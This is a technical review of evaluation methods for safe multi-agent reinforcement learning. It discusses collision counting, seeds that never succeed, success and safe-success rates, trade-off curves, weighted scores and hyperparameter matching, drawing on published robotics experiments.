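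The four-agent tests used MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), an older method in which each agent learns a policy for continuous actions. In 20,000 training episodes, unshielded MADDPG had an average of 207 collisions in the Cross layout and 14,419 in Antipodal, across ten runs. With shields, it had none in either layout. The shield prevented about one collision per 97 episodes in Cross and about 70 times as many in Antipodal, so the number of collisions a filter prevents depends heavily on the layout. In Antipodal, however, the shielded team earned less reward than the unshielded team.

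*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) also adds a filter to MADDPG, and counts training and test collisions separately. The filter predicts how each agent's action will change the distances between agents, then finds the joint action closest to the proposed one that satisfies all the constraints. When no such action exists, the "hard" version of the filter fails to correct the proposed action, while the "soft" version allows a violation but penalises its size heavily.

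Three agents trained for 8,000 episodes with each of ten seeds, then ran 100 test episodes per seed. Under normal conditions, neither version had any violations in training or testing. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues made the task harder either by starting some episodes in unsafe positions or by adding a random disturbance after each step. The totals below are their averages per seed, and dividing them by the number of episodes gives the rates per episode.

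| Condition | Method | Training total | Per training episode | Test total | Per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts | MADDPG | 174,267 | 21.8 | 1,387 | 13.9 |
| | Hard filter | 27,210 | 3.4 | 137 | 1.4 |
| | Soft filter | 3,977 | 0.50 | 53 | 0.53 |
| Disturbances | MADDPG | 194,844 | 24.4 | 1,500 | 15.0 |
| | Hard filter | 112,190 | 14.0 | 678 | 6.8 |
| | Soft filter | 3,899 | 0.49 | 41 | 0.41 |

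With unsafe starts, MADDPG has 126 times as many collisions in training as in testing, mostly because training had 80 times as many episodes. Per episode, the training rate is only 1.6 times the test rate. The soft filter's collision rate is about the same in training and testing, probably because many of its remaining collisions come from the starting positions, which no policy can change.

The soft filter was the safest method in both conditions, but with unsafe starts it earned less reward during training than plain MADDPG (−136 against −94). The 95% confidence intervals for these two rewards do not overlap, although Sheebaelhamd and colleagues describe the methods' rewards as similar in both conditions.

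*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* reports the most recent of these multi-agent experiments. Every eight steps, a learned policy gives each agent a nearby subgoal. A fixed controller steers the agent towards it and removes any part of the movement that would break a constraint, with a margin for braking distance. Because the controller has no learned parts, it works as well in the first training episode as in the last. In six simulated tasks with three agents each, the agent safety rate stayed close to 100% throughout training, while the methods that had to learn safety were unsafe early on.

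Some agents, fewer than 2%, violated a constraint even though a theorem guarantees safety at all times. The theorem assumes continuous time, but the simulator moves in discrete steps. The controller also accounts for only each agent's three nearest neighbours and obstacles, and its estimates of their positions are imperfect. An agent moving in a plane can exactly satisfy at most two active constraints at once, so a third can force a compromise among them.

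With three agents, an agent safety rate of 98% means 60 cases of an agent being unsafe in every 1,000 training episodes. That is tolerable in a simulator but might not be in a real warehouse.

In a simulator, the main drawback of safe training is usually the computing time it takes. The same study timed its constraint-manifold controller against a common kind of safety filter that solves a small optimisation problem at every step. On one GPU and with the same training settings, a full run would take an estimated 9.4 hours with the controller and 136.8 hours with the filter. This is strong evidence about speed, but the comparison did not cover the filter's safety or task performance, so it does not show which method trains more safely.

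### Seeds that never learn the task

Cumulative violations can make a failed training run look safe. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, worked with single simulated robots that learn to walk or run, for which a violation is a fall that ends the episode. Whenever a robot strays too far from its normal upright posture, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers it back. Their method, SafeExplorer, corrects the learning updates for these interventions. They compared it with PPO, which ignores safety, and with two methods that limit expected cost. On Ant, a four-legged robot, training lasted 8 million steps with ten seeds per method:

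| Method (single-agent) | Falls in training | Final return | Seeds that reached a return of 2,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 37,600 ± 11,202 | 259 ± 100 | 0 of 10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,586 ± 2,515 | 1,530 ± 368 | 0 of 10 |
| CPO | 838 ± 152 | 1,153 ± 256 | 0 of 10 |
| SafeExplorer | 866 ± 718 | 2,698 ± 237 | 10 of 10 |

CPO had the fewest falls, but its lead was well within the spread between seeds. None of its seeds reached the required return before training ended, so Daneshmand and colleagues also counted how many falls occurred before each algorithm reached it. The count was about 24 for SafeExplorer and is unknown for CPO.

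Daneshmand and colleagues treat seeds that never succeed as *censored*, much as a medical study treats patients who are still alive when it ends. A seed with 838 falls and no success would need at least 838 falls to succeed, and they report this lower bound together with the share of seeds that succeeded. Leaving out the failed seeds would make a method look too safe if it succeeded in only one of ten attempts and happened to have few falls in that run. Using a failed seed's total as its score would be worse, because a robot that never moves and never falls would then rank as the safest.

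In practice, robots sometimes avoid violations by not moving. In some of the variants that Daneshmand and colleagues tested, the policy collapsed and the robot barely moved, so it rarely fell. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues found the same in teams. When they raised the collision penalty for a simple method in which each agent learns on its own, the agents stopped pursuing their targets in two of four maps. A parked robot that stays out of the way also makes its teammates look safer, because they have one fewer moving robot to avoid.

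The ranking can also depend on the return threshold used to define success. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, PPO-Lagrangian reached a return of 2,400 with all ten seeds after about one fall, while SafeExplorer reached it with nine seeds after about eight. At thresholds of 2,850 and above, no method beat SafeExplorer on both falls and the share of successful seeds. Daneshmand and colleagues report results at seven thresholds for each robot, which is much more informative than using only one.

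The rule for deciding when a run has reached the bar also matters. They required average return to stay above the bar for a while. If a single crossing had been enough, PPO would have succeeded with all ten seeds instead of five on Go1, a simulated robot dog. Experimenters should fix both the bar and this rule before seeing any results. For a team of robots, a natural bar is a success rate, such as 90% of recent episodes.

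### Resets, exploration noise and unequal lengths

If a violation ends the episode, a method that fails early starts many more episodes within the same number of steps. On Ant, PPO fell 43 times as often as SafeExplorer over 8 million steps. An episode there lasts at most 1,000 steps, so SafeExplorer ran at least 8,000 episodes and fell in about a tenth of them. PPO can fall at most once per episode, so its fall rate per episode is at most about ten times SafeExplorer's. The number of falls per step is the better measure here.

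If a collision between any two robots resets the episode for the whole team, one pair that collides often can also keep the other robots from ever reaching the later, perhaps more crowded, part of the task.

**Exploration noise.** Learning algorithms randomly vary their actions to explore, which can cause collisions that the policy alone would have avoided. If a filter corrects unsafe actions, its protection depends on whether the noise is added before or after the correction. The shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues check actions after the noise is added, so no random action goes unchecked. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues add the noise after the correction, which can make a safe action unsafe again. This caused no violations under normal conditions, but it may have contributed to the violations that occurred under disturbances.

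Exploration noise can also cause collisions during evaluation. On their grid maps, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues kept a 5% exploration rate when evaluating the trained agents, so some of the collisions they counted may be due to random moves.

**Unequal episode lengths.** On the same grid maps, an episode ends when both agents have reached their targets, so slower agents have more time to collide. On the ISR map, independent learners took about 30 steps per episode, while agents trained with CQ-learning, which takes other agents into account only where conflicts arise, took about 9. The independent learners had 51 times as many collisions per episode but only about 14 times as many per step. The per-episode ratio is the right one for a claim about safety per delivery, because slowness is part of what makes the independent learners dangerous. The per-step ratio is better for a claim about how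 carefully the agents move.

Cumulative counts are comparable only after the same number of steps, and even then the steps may cover different amounts of time. The 8 million steps on Ant correspond to about 111 hours of robot time, but the 16 million on Go1 correspond to only 44 because each step is shorter. SafeExplorer had 830 falls on Go1, 21 times fewer than PPO but still about one every three minutes of robot time. Daneshmand and colleagues state that they do not claim the method is practical on hardware.

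### Collisions before the main run

Some methods start with a component that has already been trained, and the violations from that earlier training are easy to overlook. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues trained their filter on data from agents that took random actions from random positions, but their training totals cover only the 8,000 episodes that came afterwards. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues needed no such data because they built their shields from a model of the floor, which somebody had to supply.

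Daneshmand and colleagues did count the falls from training their recovery policies. On Ant there were 17,723, about 20 times as many as SafeExplorer had in its own training. The table shows how many times fewer falls SafeExplorer had than PPO under three ways of counting:

| Robot | Main training only | Recovery training included | Recovery training shared by 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 255 | 21.3 | 200 |
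| Ant | 43 | 2.0 | 29 |
| Go1 | 21 | 2.8 | 18 |

The first column is fair if the recovery policy is trained in a simulator and only the main training takes place on a real robot. If both take place on the robot, the second column applies to a single run, and the third applies to a laboratory that reuses the same recovery policy 40 times.

A published collision count usually covers only the final runs and leaves out the earlier tuning runs used to find settings that work. One of the baselines of Daneshmand and colleagues, adapted from Recovery RL, has a setting for how far the robot may stray before the recovery policy takes over. They tried three values on Go1, and the runs averaged 1,566, 2,132 and 2,963 falls. A paper that reported only the safest value would give 1,566 falls, although finding that value on a real robot, with a single run for each of the three, would have caused about 6,660.

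There are good reasons not to count collisions that happen during tuning. Most researchers tune in simulators, where collisions do no harm, and a good setting may carry over to many later tasks. Counting them would also penalise a method for being tuned carefully.

But tuning runs try bad settings by design, so they are often less safe than the final run. In SafeExplorer, one setting controls how strongly the main policy imitates successful recoveries. Raising it to ten times the default increased falls on HalfCheetah from 33 to 142. A user with a different robot would not know the right value in advance and might have to go through similar runs to find it.

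Collisions in tuning runs belong in the total if the tuning has to be done on the real machines. If it can be done in a simulator, they belong in a separate figure next to the count for the final runs. Either way, every method should get the same tuning budget, so that no method is penalized for being tuned more carefully. If all tuning is done on real robots, a method with 100 collisions per run that needs 30 runs to find good settings causes more collisions in total (3,000) than one with 400 collisions per run that needs three (1,200).

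## Task success and how to weigh it against safety

A robot that never leaves its charging bay causes no collisions in tuning, training or testing, so it would score very well on every safety measure described so far. A comparison therefore also needs a measure of task success and a rule for weighing it against safety, and both choices can change which method ranks first.

### Measures of the task

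As before, a trained policy controls $N$ agents in $K$ test episodes. If $r_{k,t}$ is the team's reward at step $t$ of episode $k$, the *mean return* is

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k} r_{k,t}.$$

Return is the right measure for claims about how well an algorithm solves a constrained Markov game, because it is what training tries to increase. It is a poorer measure of task completion, because most reward functions also give credit for partial progress. In the navigation task of Zheng and colleagues, four agents pass two rows of obstacles and gather at a shared destination. MAPPO, which ignores the constraint, had a higher return than SafeDiSTL (130 compared with 125), but it completed the task in only 51% of episodes, while SafeDiSTL completed it in 72%. In their transport task with one obstacle, MACPO had an average return of 49 but never delivered the payload.

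The *goal-reaching rate* is the share of agents that reach their goals. Let $g_{k,i}$ be 1 if agent $i$ reaches its goal in episode $k$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{goal-reaching rate} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{k,i}.$$

The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the whole team completes the task:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k,$$

where $G_k$ is 1 if the team completes the task in episode $k$. If the task is for every agent to reach its own goal, $G_k$ is the product of the $g_{k,i}$. Four robots that each deliver their parcel in 90% of episodes may then have a success rate anywhere between 60% and 90%. The goal-reaching rate suits separate parcels, where three deliveries out of four are worth about three quarters of the job. The success rate suits a single heavy payload, which is either at its destination or not.

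Both rates depend on what counts as arriving. Zheng and colleagues require all four agents to stay within 2.6 m of the destination for the last 20 steps. Xiao and colleagues tested three arrival distances. At 1 m, their method succeeded in 99% of trials and a baseline called MATD3 in 72%. At 0.3 m, the figures were 95% and 48%, so the stricter definition widened the gap from 27 percentage points to 47.

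*Completion time* is the number of steps the team takes to finish, which makes episodes it never finishes hard to score. At an arrival distance of 0.3 m, Xiao and colleagues report an average of 162 steps with their safety filter and 160 without it, but the unfiltered team succeeded in only 52% of trials. They do not state how failed trials enter the average. Counting a crashed trial as the number of steps it lasted makes a method that crashes early look fast, while counting only successful trials removes the hardest starting positions from the weaker method's average. It is safer to compare times only on starting positions where both methods succeed, or to count every failure as the full time limit.

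Finally, the *safe-success rate* is the share of episodes in which the team completes the task and every agent stays safe:

$$\text{safe-success rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k \prod_{i=1}^{N}\delta_{k,i},$$

where the product is the same as in the joint safety rate.

This rate has to come from the individual episodes. A success rate $S$ and a joint safety rate $J$ only narrow it down to

$$\max(0,\ S+J-1)\ \le\ \text{safe-success rate}\ \le\ \min(S, J).$$

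In the transport task with one obstacle, MAPPO-Lagrangian delivered the payload in 33.9% of episodes and avoided violations in 33.4%. Given those two rates, the safe-success rate, meaning the share of episodes that did both, could be anywhere from 0% to 33.4%. The measured value was 7.0%, so the payload did not arrive in about four fifths of the safe episodes.

### What "success" excludes

Some papers include safety in their definition of success. Xiao and colleagues count a trial as a failure if any robot collides, so their success rate is a safe-success rate. Because their trials end at the first collision, the rate of task completion regardless of collisions is unknown.

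*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Parimi and Williams, 2025) uses "success" differently, in a sense that does not exclude incurring cost. Its method learns to estimate the distance and cost between pairs of positions, then searches for routes that avoid costly regions. With 20 agents on the paper's hardest navigation problems, both this method and a version of the search that ignores cost had a success rate of 100%, but the average cumulative cost was 8.36 for the method and 11.96 for the version that ignores cost.

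That 100% is a success rate, while the 68% that Xiao and colleagues report for eight robots is a safe-success rate, so the two are not comparable, even apart from the different tasks. Authors can prevent this confusion by reporting how many episodes ended in safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Readers can then calculate any rate for the whole team from those four counts.

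### Inaction and deadlock

If all agents start in safe positions and nothing else moves, a team that stays still has a joint safety rate of 100%. Training can drift towards this solution whenever the weighted cost outweighs the task reward. Feng and colleagues warn that if the cost limit is too low, a policy reduces cost instead of reaching its goals. In a task where three agents had to form a triangle, Wang and colleagues saw agents trained with MACPO retreat towards the corners.

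The clearest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues' ablation study of SafeDiSTL. Four variants divided the cost equally among the agents instead of by influence. In the transport task with three obstacles, these variants avoided violations in 50% to 71% of episodes, against 17% for the full method, but none delivered the payload in more than 2% of episodes. The full method ranked last of the five on safety but first on safe success, with 3.5% against at most 0.6% for the variants. Zheng and colleagues explain that equal shares push all three agents to correct the same mistake, so their corrections conflict and the payload gets stuck.

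That is a form of *deadlock*, in which agents block one another and none can make progress. Safety filters can cause it too, because stopping is often the safest action available. Xiao and colleagues increased the number of robots under their filter from five to eight:

| Number of robots | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that succeeded | 88% | 84% | 78% | 68% |
| Trials that ran out of time | 12% | 16% | 22% | 32% |

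The robots that arrive first stop near the goals and take up the space. The filter keeps the others from forcing their way in, so they wander or wait outside until time runs out. No robot collided in any of these trials, so the problem shows up only in the task measures.

A team that runs out of time may be deadlocked or just slow. An experimenter can tell which by rerunning the episode with a much longer limit, since only a slow team will finish. Logging the longest period in which no unfinished robot gets closer to its goal also helps, because it detects robots that shuffle back and forth as well as those that stand still.

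A policy can also be fairly safe and useless while its agents keep moving. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present a method called CG-CMARL that shows this well because its caution is adjustable after training. For each pair of agents, it learns one estimate of future task reward and another of future collisions. At each step, the agents exchange messages to find a joint action with a high total of

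$$Q_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, Q_{\text{safety}},$$

where $Q_{\text{safety}}$ becomes more negative as the expected number of collisions rises. The experimenter sets the penalty weight $\lambda$, so one trained model gives a whole series of policies.

In the largest test, ten agents had to spread out over ten landmarks without overlapping. Coverage is the share of landmarks with an agent close by at the end of the episode. The results are averages over two seeds:

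| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Colliding pairs per step | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1223 | 27.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.1074 | 27.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.0815 | 24.7% |
| 1 | 0.0534 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 0.0343 | 12.2% |
| 5 | 0.0198 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.0157 | 0.5% |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 1 halves the collisions and reduces coverage by about a fifth, a trade-off many users would accept. Raising it from 1 to 10 removes 71% of the remaining collisions but also nearly all the coverage. At a weight of 10, the team covers about one landmark every 19 episodes. There are only two seeds, but this drop in coverage is far larger than the difference between them.

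Amaya-Corredor and colleagues attribute the collapse to erratic evasive movements, which can cause new collisions. With three agents, raising the weight from 5 to 10 reduced coverage from 3.9% to 1.3%. Collisions rose slightly, but the rise is within the spread between seeds.

### Four methods and four winners

The following example is invented. Four methods each run for 100 test episodes, so every count is also a percentage.

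| Method | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Success rate | Joint safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 92 | 90 |
| B | 69 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 99 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| D | 68 | 28 | 2 | 2 | 96 | 70 |

D has the highest success rate, C the highest joint safety rate and A the highest safe-success rate. B has the highest success rate among the methods that are safe in at least 95% of episodes. An author could therefore present any of the four as the best method by choosing the measure on which it ranks first.

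### Trade-off curves

The most informative way to present safety and task performance together is to plot them on separate axes rather than merge them into one score. A method is *Pareto-optimal* if no other method is at least as good on both axes and better on one. These methods form the Pareto front, and any method behind it is a poor choice for any user. Such a plot suits research on general-purpose algorithms, whose future users will differ in how much risk they accept.

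A Pareto front excludes bad options, but the methods on it can still be poor choices. All four methods in the invented example are Pareto-optimal, including C, which almost never finishes. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues mark the policy with 0.5% coverage as Pareto-optimal because no other policy in the sweep has fewer collisions. The motionless team is also on the front unless another method is equally safe and accomplishes something.

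The plot is fair only if every method is run at a similar number of trade-off settings. In the ten-agent test, CG-CMARL had eight points and MAPPO-Lagrangian had one. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues state that for any given safety level, the best points of CG-CMARL match or beat the coverage of every baseline. Their results do not support this for ten agents. MAPPO-Lagrangian averaged 0.0247 colliding pairs per step and 12.6% coverage, which is better on both axes than CG-CMARL with a weight of 2. But its coverage had a standard deviation of 12.3 percentage points over only two seeds, which is too noisy to show that MAPPO-Lagrangian is better either. Training MAPPO-Lagrangian with several cost thresholds would have given a curve to compare.

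Sweeping the cost threshold also reveals effects that a test at one threshold can miss. In a single-agent experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with thresholds of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the threshold from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. If another algorithm lost less reward under the tighter threshold, the ranking of the two could depend on the threshold chosen.

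The axes of a trade-off plot should also measure separate things. Zheng and colleagues describe the vertical axis of their plots as constraint satisfaction, but for transport and navigation it shows the safe-success rate. MAPPO-Lagrangian therefore appears at 7.0% in the transport task with one obstacle, although 33.4% of its episodes had no violation. A method that often fails the task looks unsafe on such a plot even if it rarely violates the constraint.

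### Safe-success rate

The safe-success rate is the best single metric when the user needs the task completed without incidents and all other outcomes are about equally bad. It is also hard to game, because both motionless and reckless teams score zero.

Its weakness is that it counts a late parcel and a crash as the same failure. In the invented example, B and D score almost the same, at 69% and 68%, but B has one unsafe episode and D has 30. An operator whose robots work near people should prefer B.

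The navigation results of Zheng and colleagues show how the measures come apart in practice. The last row is one of the variants with equal cost shares. Apart from return, the figures are percentages of episodes, averaged over six seeds:

| Method | Return | Success | No violation | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 130.4 | 51.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| MACPO | 90.3 | 11.9 | 31.3 | 4.4 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 114.1 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 32.8 |
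| SafeDiSTL | 125.1 | 71.9 | 54.7 | 43.9 |
| Equal shares, cost per step | 39.6 | 12.6 | 90.4 | 12.0 |

MAPPO scores highest on return, the equal-shares variant on safety, and SafeDiSTL on both success and safe success. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the constraint here, staying within communication range, also helps with the task because a tight group is less likely to hit obstacles. If so, safety and success do not always conflict.

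Zheng and colleagues report an improvement of 11.1% in navigation. The increase from 32.8% to 43.9% is 11.1 percentage points, or about 34% in relative terms. In transport, they report that SafeDiSTL has 1.6 to 5.1 times the safe-success rate of the constrained baselines. The highest ratio is against MAPPO-Lagrangian with one obstacle. Plain MAPPO did slightly better than MAPPO-Lagrangian there, so SafeDiSTL's rate was 4.0 times that of the best baseline of any kind. With two obstacles, SafeDiSTL's rate was 16.2%, compared with 4.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. These ratios are large partly because the baselines did so poorly. With three obstacles, more than 96% of SafeDiSTL's episodes ended without a safe delivery.

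A related measure, *safe return*, keeps the return of safe episodes and sets the return of unsafe ones to zero. It gives credit for partial progress, so it is useful when few teams finish. In navigation, SafeDiSTL had a safe return of 75.3 and MAPPO-Lagrangian had 69.8, with standard deviations of about 10, so SafeDiSTL's lead is much less clear than on safe success. Safe return makes no sense when returns are negative. In the particle tasks of Wang and colleagues, the reward is minus the distance to the target, so the zero assigned to a crash would be higher than the return of almost every safe episode.

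### Ranking by performance above a safety threshold

Another rule is to discard every method that fails a safety requirement, then rank the rest by performance. It suits cases where a law, a contract or an engineer has fixed the requirement and safety beyond it has little value.

The safety requirement determines which method wins, so it has to come from the application, not from the results. In the invented example, B wins if the team must be safe in at least 95% of episodes. If the requirement is 90%, A also qualifies and wins. If it is 100%, only C qualifies, so it wins with a success rate of 5%. Also requiring a minimum success rate would prevent that.

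CRAX, the single-agent benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues, ranks methods this way. A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, and the safe algorithm with the highest reward wins the task. The benchmark has eight kinds of task at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 24. The table shows four of the eight algorithms. FOCOPS limits the size of each policy update, and P3O increases a penalty on cost while the policy exceeds the threshold.

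| Algorithm (single-agent) | Tasks in which it was safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 of 24 | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 of 24 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 of 24 | 6 |
| P3O | 17 of 24 | 8 |

P3O has the most wins, although it broke the threshold in seven tasks. This rule treats breaking the threshold the same as finishing second, which is reasonable for someone who will test several algorithms on a task and keep the best safe one. Someone who has to choose one algorithm in advance for a new task should care more about the middle column, where PPO-Lagrangian is clearly ahead.

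PPO does not account for cost, yet it has as many wins as PPO-Lagrangian. In two tasks at the easiest level, even PPO's cost ended up below the threshold, so the safety requirement excluded no algorithm and the ranking depended only on reward. A benchmark should leave such tasks out of a safety ranking or list them separately. Win counts also don't show how large each lead was.

Thresholds are especially useful for tasks that never finish. In Zheng and colleagues' traffic task, vehicles keep arriving, so they measure completed trips instead of a success rate. The task limits the number of vehicles in the central region, and all three constrained methods exceeded that limit for less than 1% as long as MAPPO did. If that is safe enough, the methods can be ranked by completed trips. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO, MACPO 48% and MAPPO-Lagrangian 43%.

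But a simpler variant that divides the cost equally kept 79% and spent 0.5% as much time above the limit as MAPPO. The gap between it and SafeDiSTL is only slightly larger than the spread between SafeDiSTL's seeds, so the variant may not really be better. Still, these results give no sign that dividing the cost according to influence, the central idea of SafeDiSTL, helps in the traffic task.

### Weighted scores and counting safety twice

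A weighted score adds the two measures together, for instance as

$$W = S + w\,J,$$

where $S$ is the success rate, $J$ the joint safety rate and $w$ the number of points of success that one point of safety is worth. In the invented example, D wins if $w$ is below 0.2, A if it is between 0.2 and about 2.4, B from there up to 65, and C above 65. Each method wins for some weight, so the score is only as good as the reason for choosing $w$.

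A weighted score suits decisions where both kinds of harm have a known price, but it is much less suited to injuries to people. Suppose each failed delivery costs a warehouse $10 and each unsafe episode costs it $20, so that $w$ is 2. Over 100 episodes, A has 8 failures and 10 unsafe episodes, which cost $280. B has 30 failures and one unsafe episode, which cost $320, so A is the better purchase.

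Now suppose the analyst uses the safe-success rate to measure the task and still charges $20 for each unsafe episode. A has 16 episodes without a safe success and its bill rises to $360, while B has 31 and a bill of $330. B now looks cheaper only because each unsafe delivery costs $10 as a failure and another $20 as a violation. Both charges are correct if a collision usually ruins the parcel as well, but if the parcel arrives intact, the score counts safety twice.

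Wang and colleagues use a composite score in their continuous-time experiments. At each step, they add a task cost $\ell_t$, such as the distance to the target, and a constraint penalty $\kappa_t$. The score for an episode is

$$-\sum_t (\ell_t + \kappa_t).$$

Each overlap enters this sum once, so the score does not count safety twice, but it does implicitly weight safety against task success. In the particle tasks, the penalty for an overlap is 10, the same as for spending ten steps at a distance of 1 from the target.

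The double counting arises when a reader takes the score as a measure of task performance and compares it alongside the violation rate, which Wang and colleagues also report. Consider two invented methods:

| Method | Task cost | Average penalty | Total cost | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 5 | 45 | 10% |
| Q | 44 | 0 | 44 | 0% |

P is better at the task, and Q has the lower total cost only because that total includes a penalty for violations, which Q commits at a lower rate. Comparing the two on both total cost and violation rate therefore counts safety twice. The simplest test for double counting is to remove the penalty and see whether the ranking by performance changes.

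Wang and colleagues plot learning curves of the composite score. They also plot "cost" against constraint violations and report that their method is close to the lowest on both in every scenario, but they do not state whether this cost includes the penalty. If the penalty is excluded, the plots are evidence that the method is both safer and better at the task than most of its rivals. Otherwise, some of its apparent lead in performance may be its lead in safety counted twice, and separate totals for $\ell_t$ and $\kappa_t$ would show how much.

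## Matched hyperparameters and equal tuning effort

Almost every safe method has at least one setting that trades task success for safety, such as a penalty weight, a starting value for the multiplier or a safety margin. The value chosen for this setting partly determines where the method lands on a trade-off plot. Authors usually respond by stating that they matched hyperparameters across methods, but "matched" can mean at least four things, and which method wins can depend on the meaning used.

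### Four meanings of "matched"

The strictest form of matching gives all methods identical values for all settings. Gu and colleagues did this for three methods that ignore cost (MAPPO and two relatives, HAPPO and IPPO); all three used a policy learning rate of 0.00009 and made five passes over each batch of data. Identical values are easy to check and work well in ablation studies, where two versions of one method differ in a single component. But if an author develops a new method at a learning rate of 0.0003 and then runs the baselines at the same rate, the author has tuned only the new method.

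Some settings also have no counterpart in other methods. MACPO has no policy learning rate, because its trust region and a line search determine the size of each step. Unlike MAPPO, it needs a limit on how far the policy may move, which Gu and colleagues set to 0.0065 in the MuJoCo tasks and 0.001 in Robosuite. Settings with the same name can also differ in meaning. In the single-agent benchmark CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues update the multiplier with the excess cost per step. A multiplier learning rate of 3 is therefore equivalent to 0.003 on the cost of a whole episode if episodes last 1,000 steps, but to 0.015 if they last 200.

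A looser approach is to use *identical values for shared components only*. Zhang and colleagues gave MAPPO-Lagrangian the same kind of graph neural network as Def-MARL and the penalty baselines, with the same learning rate and batch size, and chose the remaining settings separately. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues took a similar approach with the PPO-based single-agent methods in CRAX. This keeps readers from mistaking the benefit of a better network for the benefit of a better way of handling constraints. However, the shared values may still suit one method more than another, and researchers must still find another way to set penalty weights and multiplier rates.

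Authors can also run each method with its *published values*. This requires no tuning, and the people who invented a method usually know how to set it. But they chose those values for their own tasks, code and cost thresholds. The same algorithm can behave differently under two sets of defaults. Tomilin and colleagues trained single-agent PPO-Lagrangian on a speed-limit task twice, once with their own code and once with the default settings of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning. Both versions ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost near the threshold of 25, but their own version levelled off after about 1.0 million steps and the OmniSafe version after about 1.9 million. Slightly different physics engines may explain part of this difference.

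Finally, researchers can give every method an *equal tuning budget* and use the best values found for each. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) tested seven versions of single-agent PPO with the same 625 settings, running each setting 200 times in each of five tasks. An equal budget shows how well each method works after the same amount of effort, which is what most users want to know. It also takes a lot of compute. That study used about 4.5 years of GPU time, although few comparisons need so many runs.

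Equal tuning budgets are not perfectly neutral. Someone still has to choose the search ranges, and the budget excludes the months of informal tuning that a new method's inventors have already done. The same budget also covers each setting less thoroughly when a method has more of them. In a grid search with nine trials, researchers can try nine values of a single setting, but only three values each of two settings. This seems fair, because a user would face the same difficulty.

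The most convincing way to show that one method is better than another is to combine these approaches. The experimenter fixes the network and other shared parts that are not under test, gives every method an equal budget for tuning the rest, and includes each method's published values in the search. Learning rates belong in the search even though the methods share them, as the CRAX results for similar settings show.

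### A shared setting that changed the ranking

Tomilin and colleagues took the basic PPO settings for CRAX from Brax, a simulator whose defaults suit walking and running tasks without safety constraints. One of these settings is the clipping limit. PPO makes actions that turned out well more likely, and a limit of 0.3 removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than 30% in one round of updates. FOCOPS has no clipping limit and restricts its updates in another way.

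Tomilin and colleagues then tested lower limits, with three seeds per setting. In Point Goal, a simple robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. In Point Push, it pushes a block to the goals. The table shows the average reward. PPO-PID is a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts the multiplier more responsively.

| Method (single-agent) | Point Goal, limit 0.3 | Point Goal, limit 0.1 | Point Push, limit 0.3 | Point Push, limit 0.1 |
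|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 37.2 | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPO-PID | 34.0 | 37.3 | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS (no limit) | 36.8 | 36.8 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

FOCOPS ranks first on both tasks when the other three algorithms use 0.3 and last on both when they use 0.1. This setting affects the other three but not FOCOPS, and 0.3 happened to be a poor value for them, so the comparison favoured FOCOPS unintentionally.

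FOCOPS also lost its lead on a third task, Reacher Reach, but the results there vary too much to rely on. With default settings, P3O earned a reward of 31.4 in a three-seed sweep and 98.6 in the ten-seed main experiment.

The main CRAX results used the limit of 0.3 throughout. The eight task wins for P3O and six for FOCOPS reported earlier therefore come from the Brax defaults, and tuning could change these counts.

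Lowering the limit helped all three methods that have one, but some shared settings help one method and harm another. The entropy coefficient sets how strongly a policy is rewarded for keeping its actions random, which makes it continue to explore. On Point Push, raising the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 increased the reward of PPO-Lagrangian from 25.3 to 70.1 and reduced that of FOCOPS from 50.3 to 29.3. An author who used either value for both methods could truthfully report identical hyperparameters, but FOCOPS would have the higher reward at 0.005 and PPO-Lagrangian would have the higher reward at 0.02.

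Comparing a tuned PPO-Lagrangian with an untuned FOCOPS would be just as unfair. FOCOPS has its own coefficient that discourages large policy changes. Lowering it from 1.5 to 0.5 raised the reward on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, in longer runs than those in the table. The gap between the two methods is then about 10 points, compared with 31 in the table.

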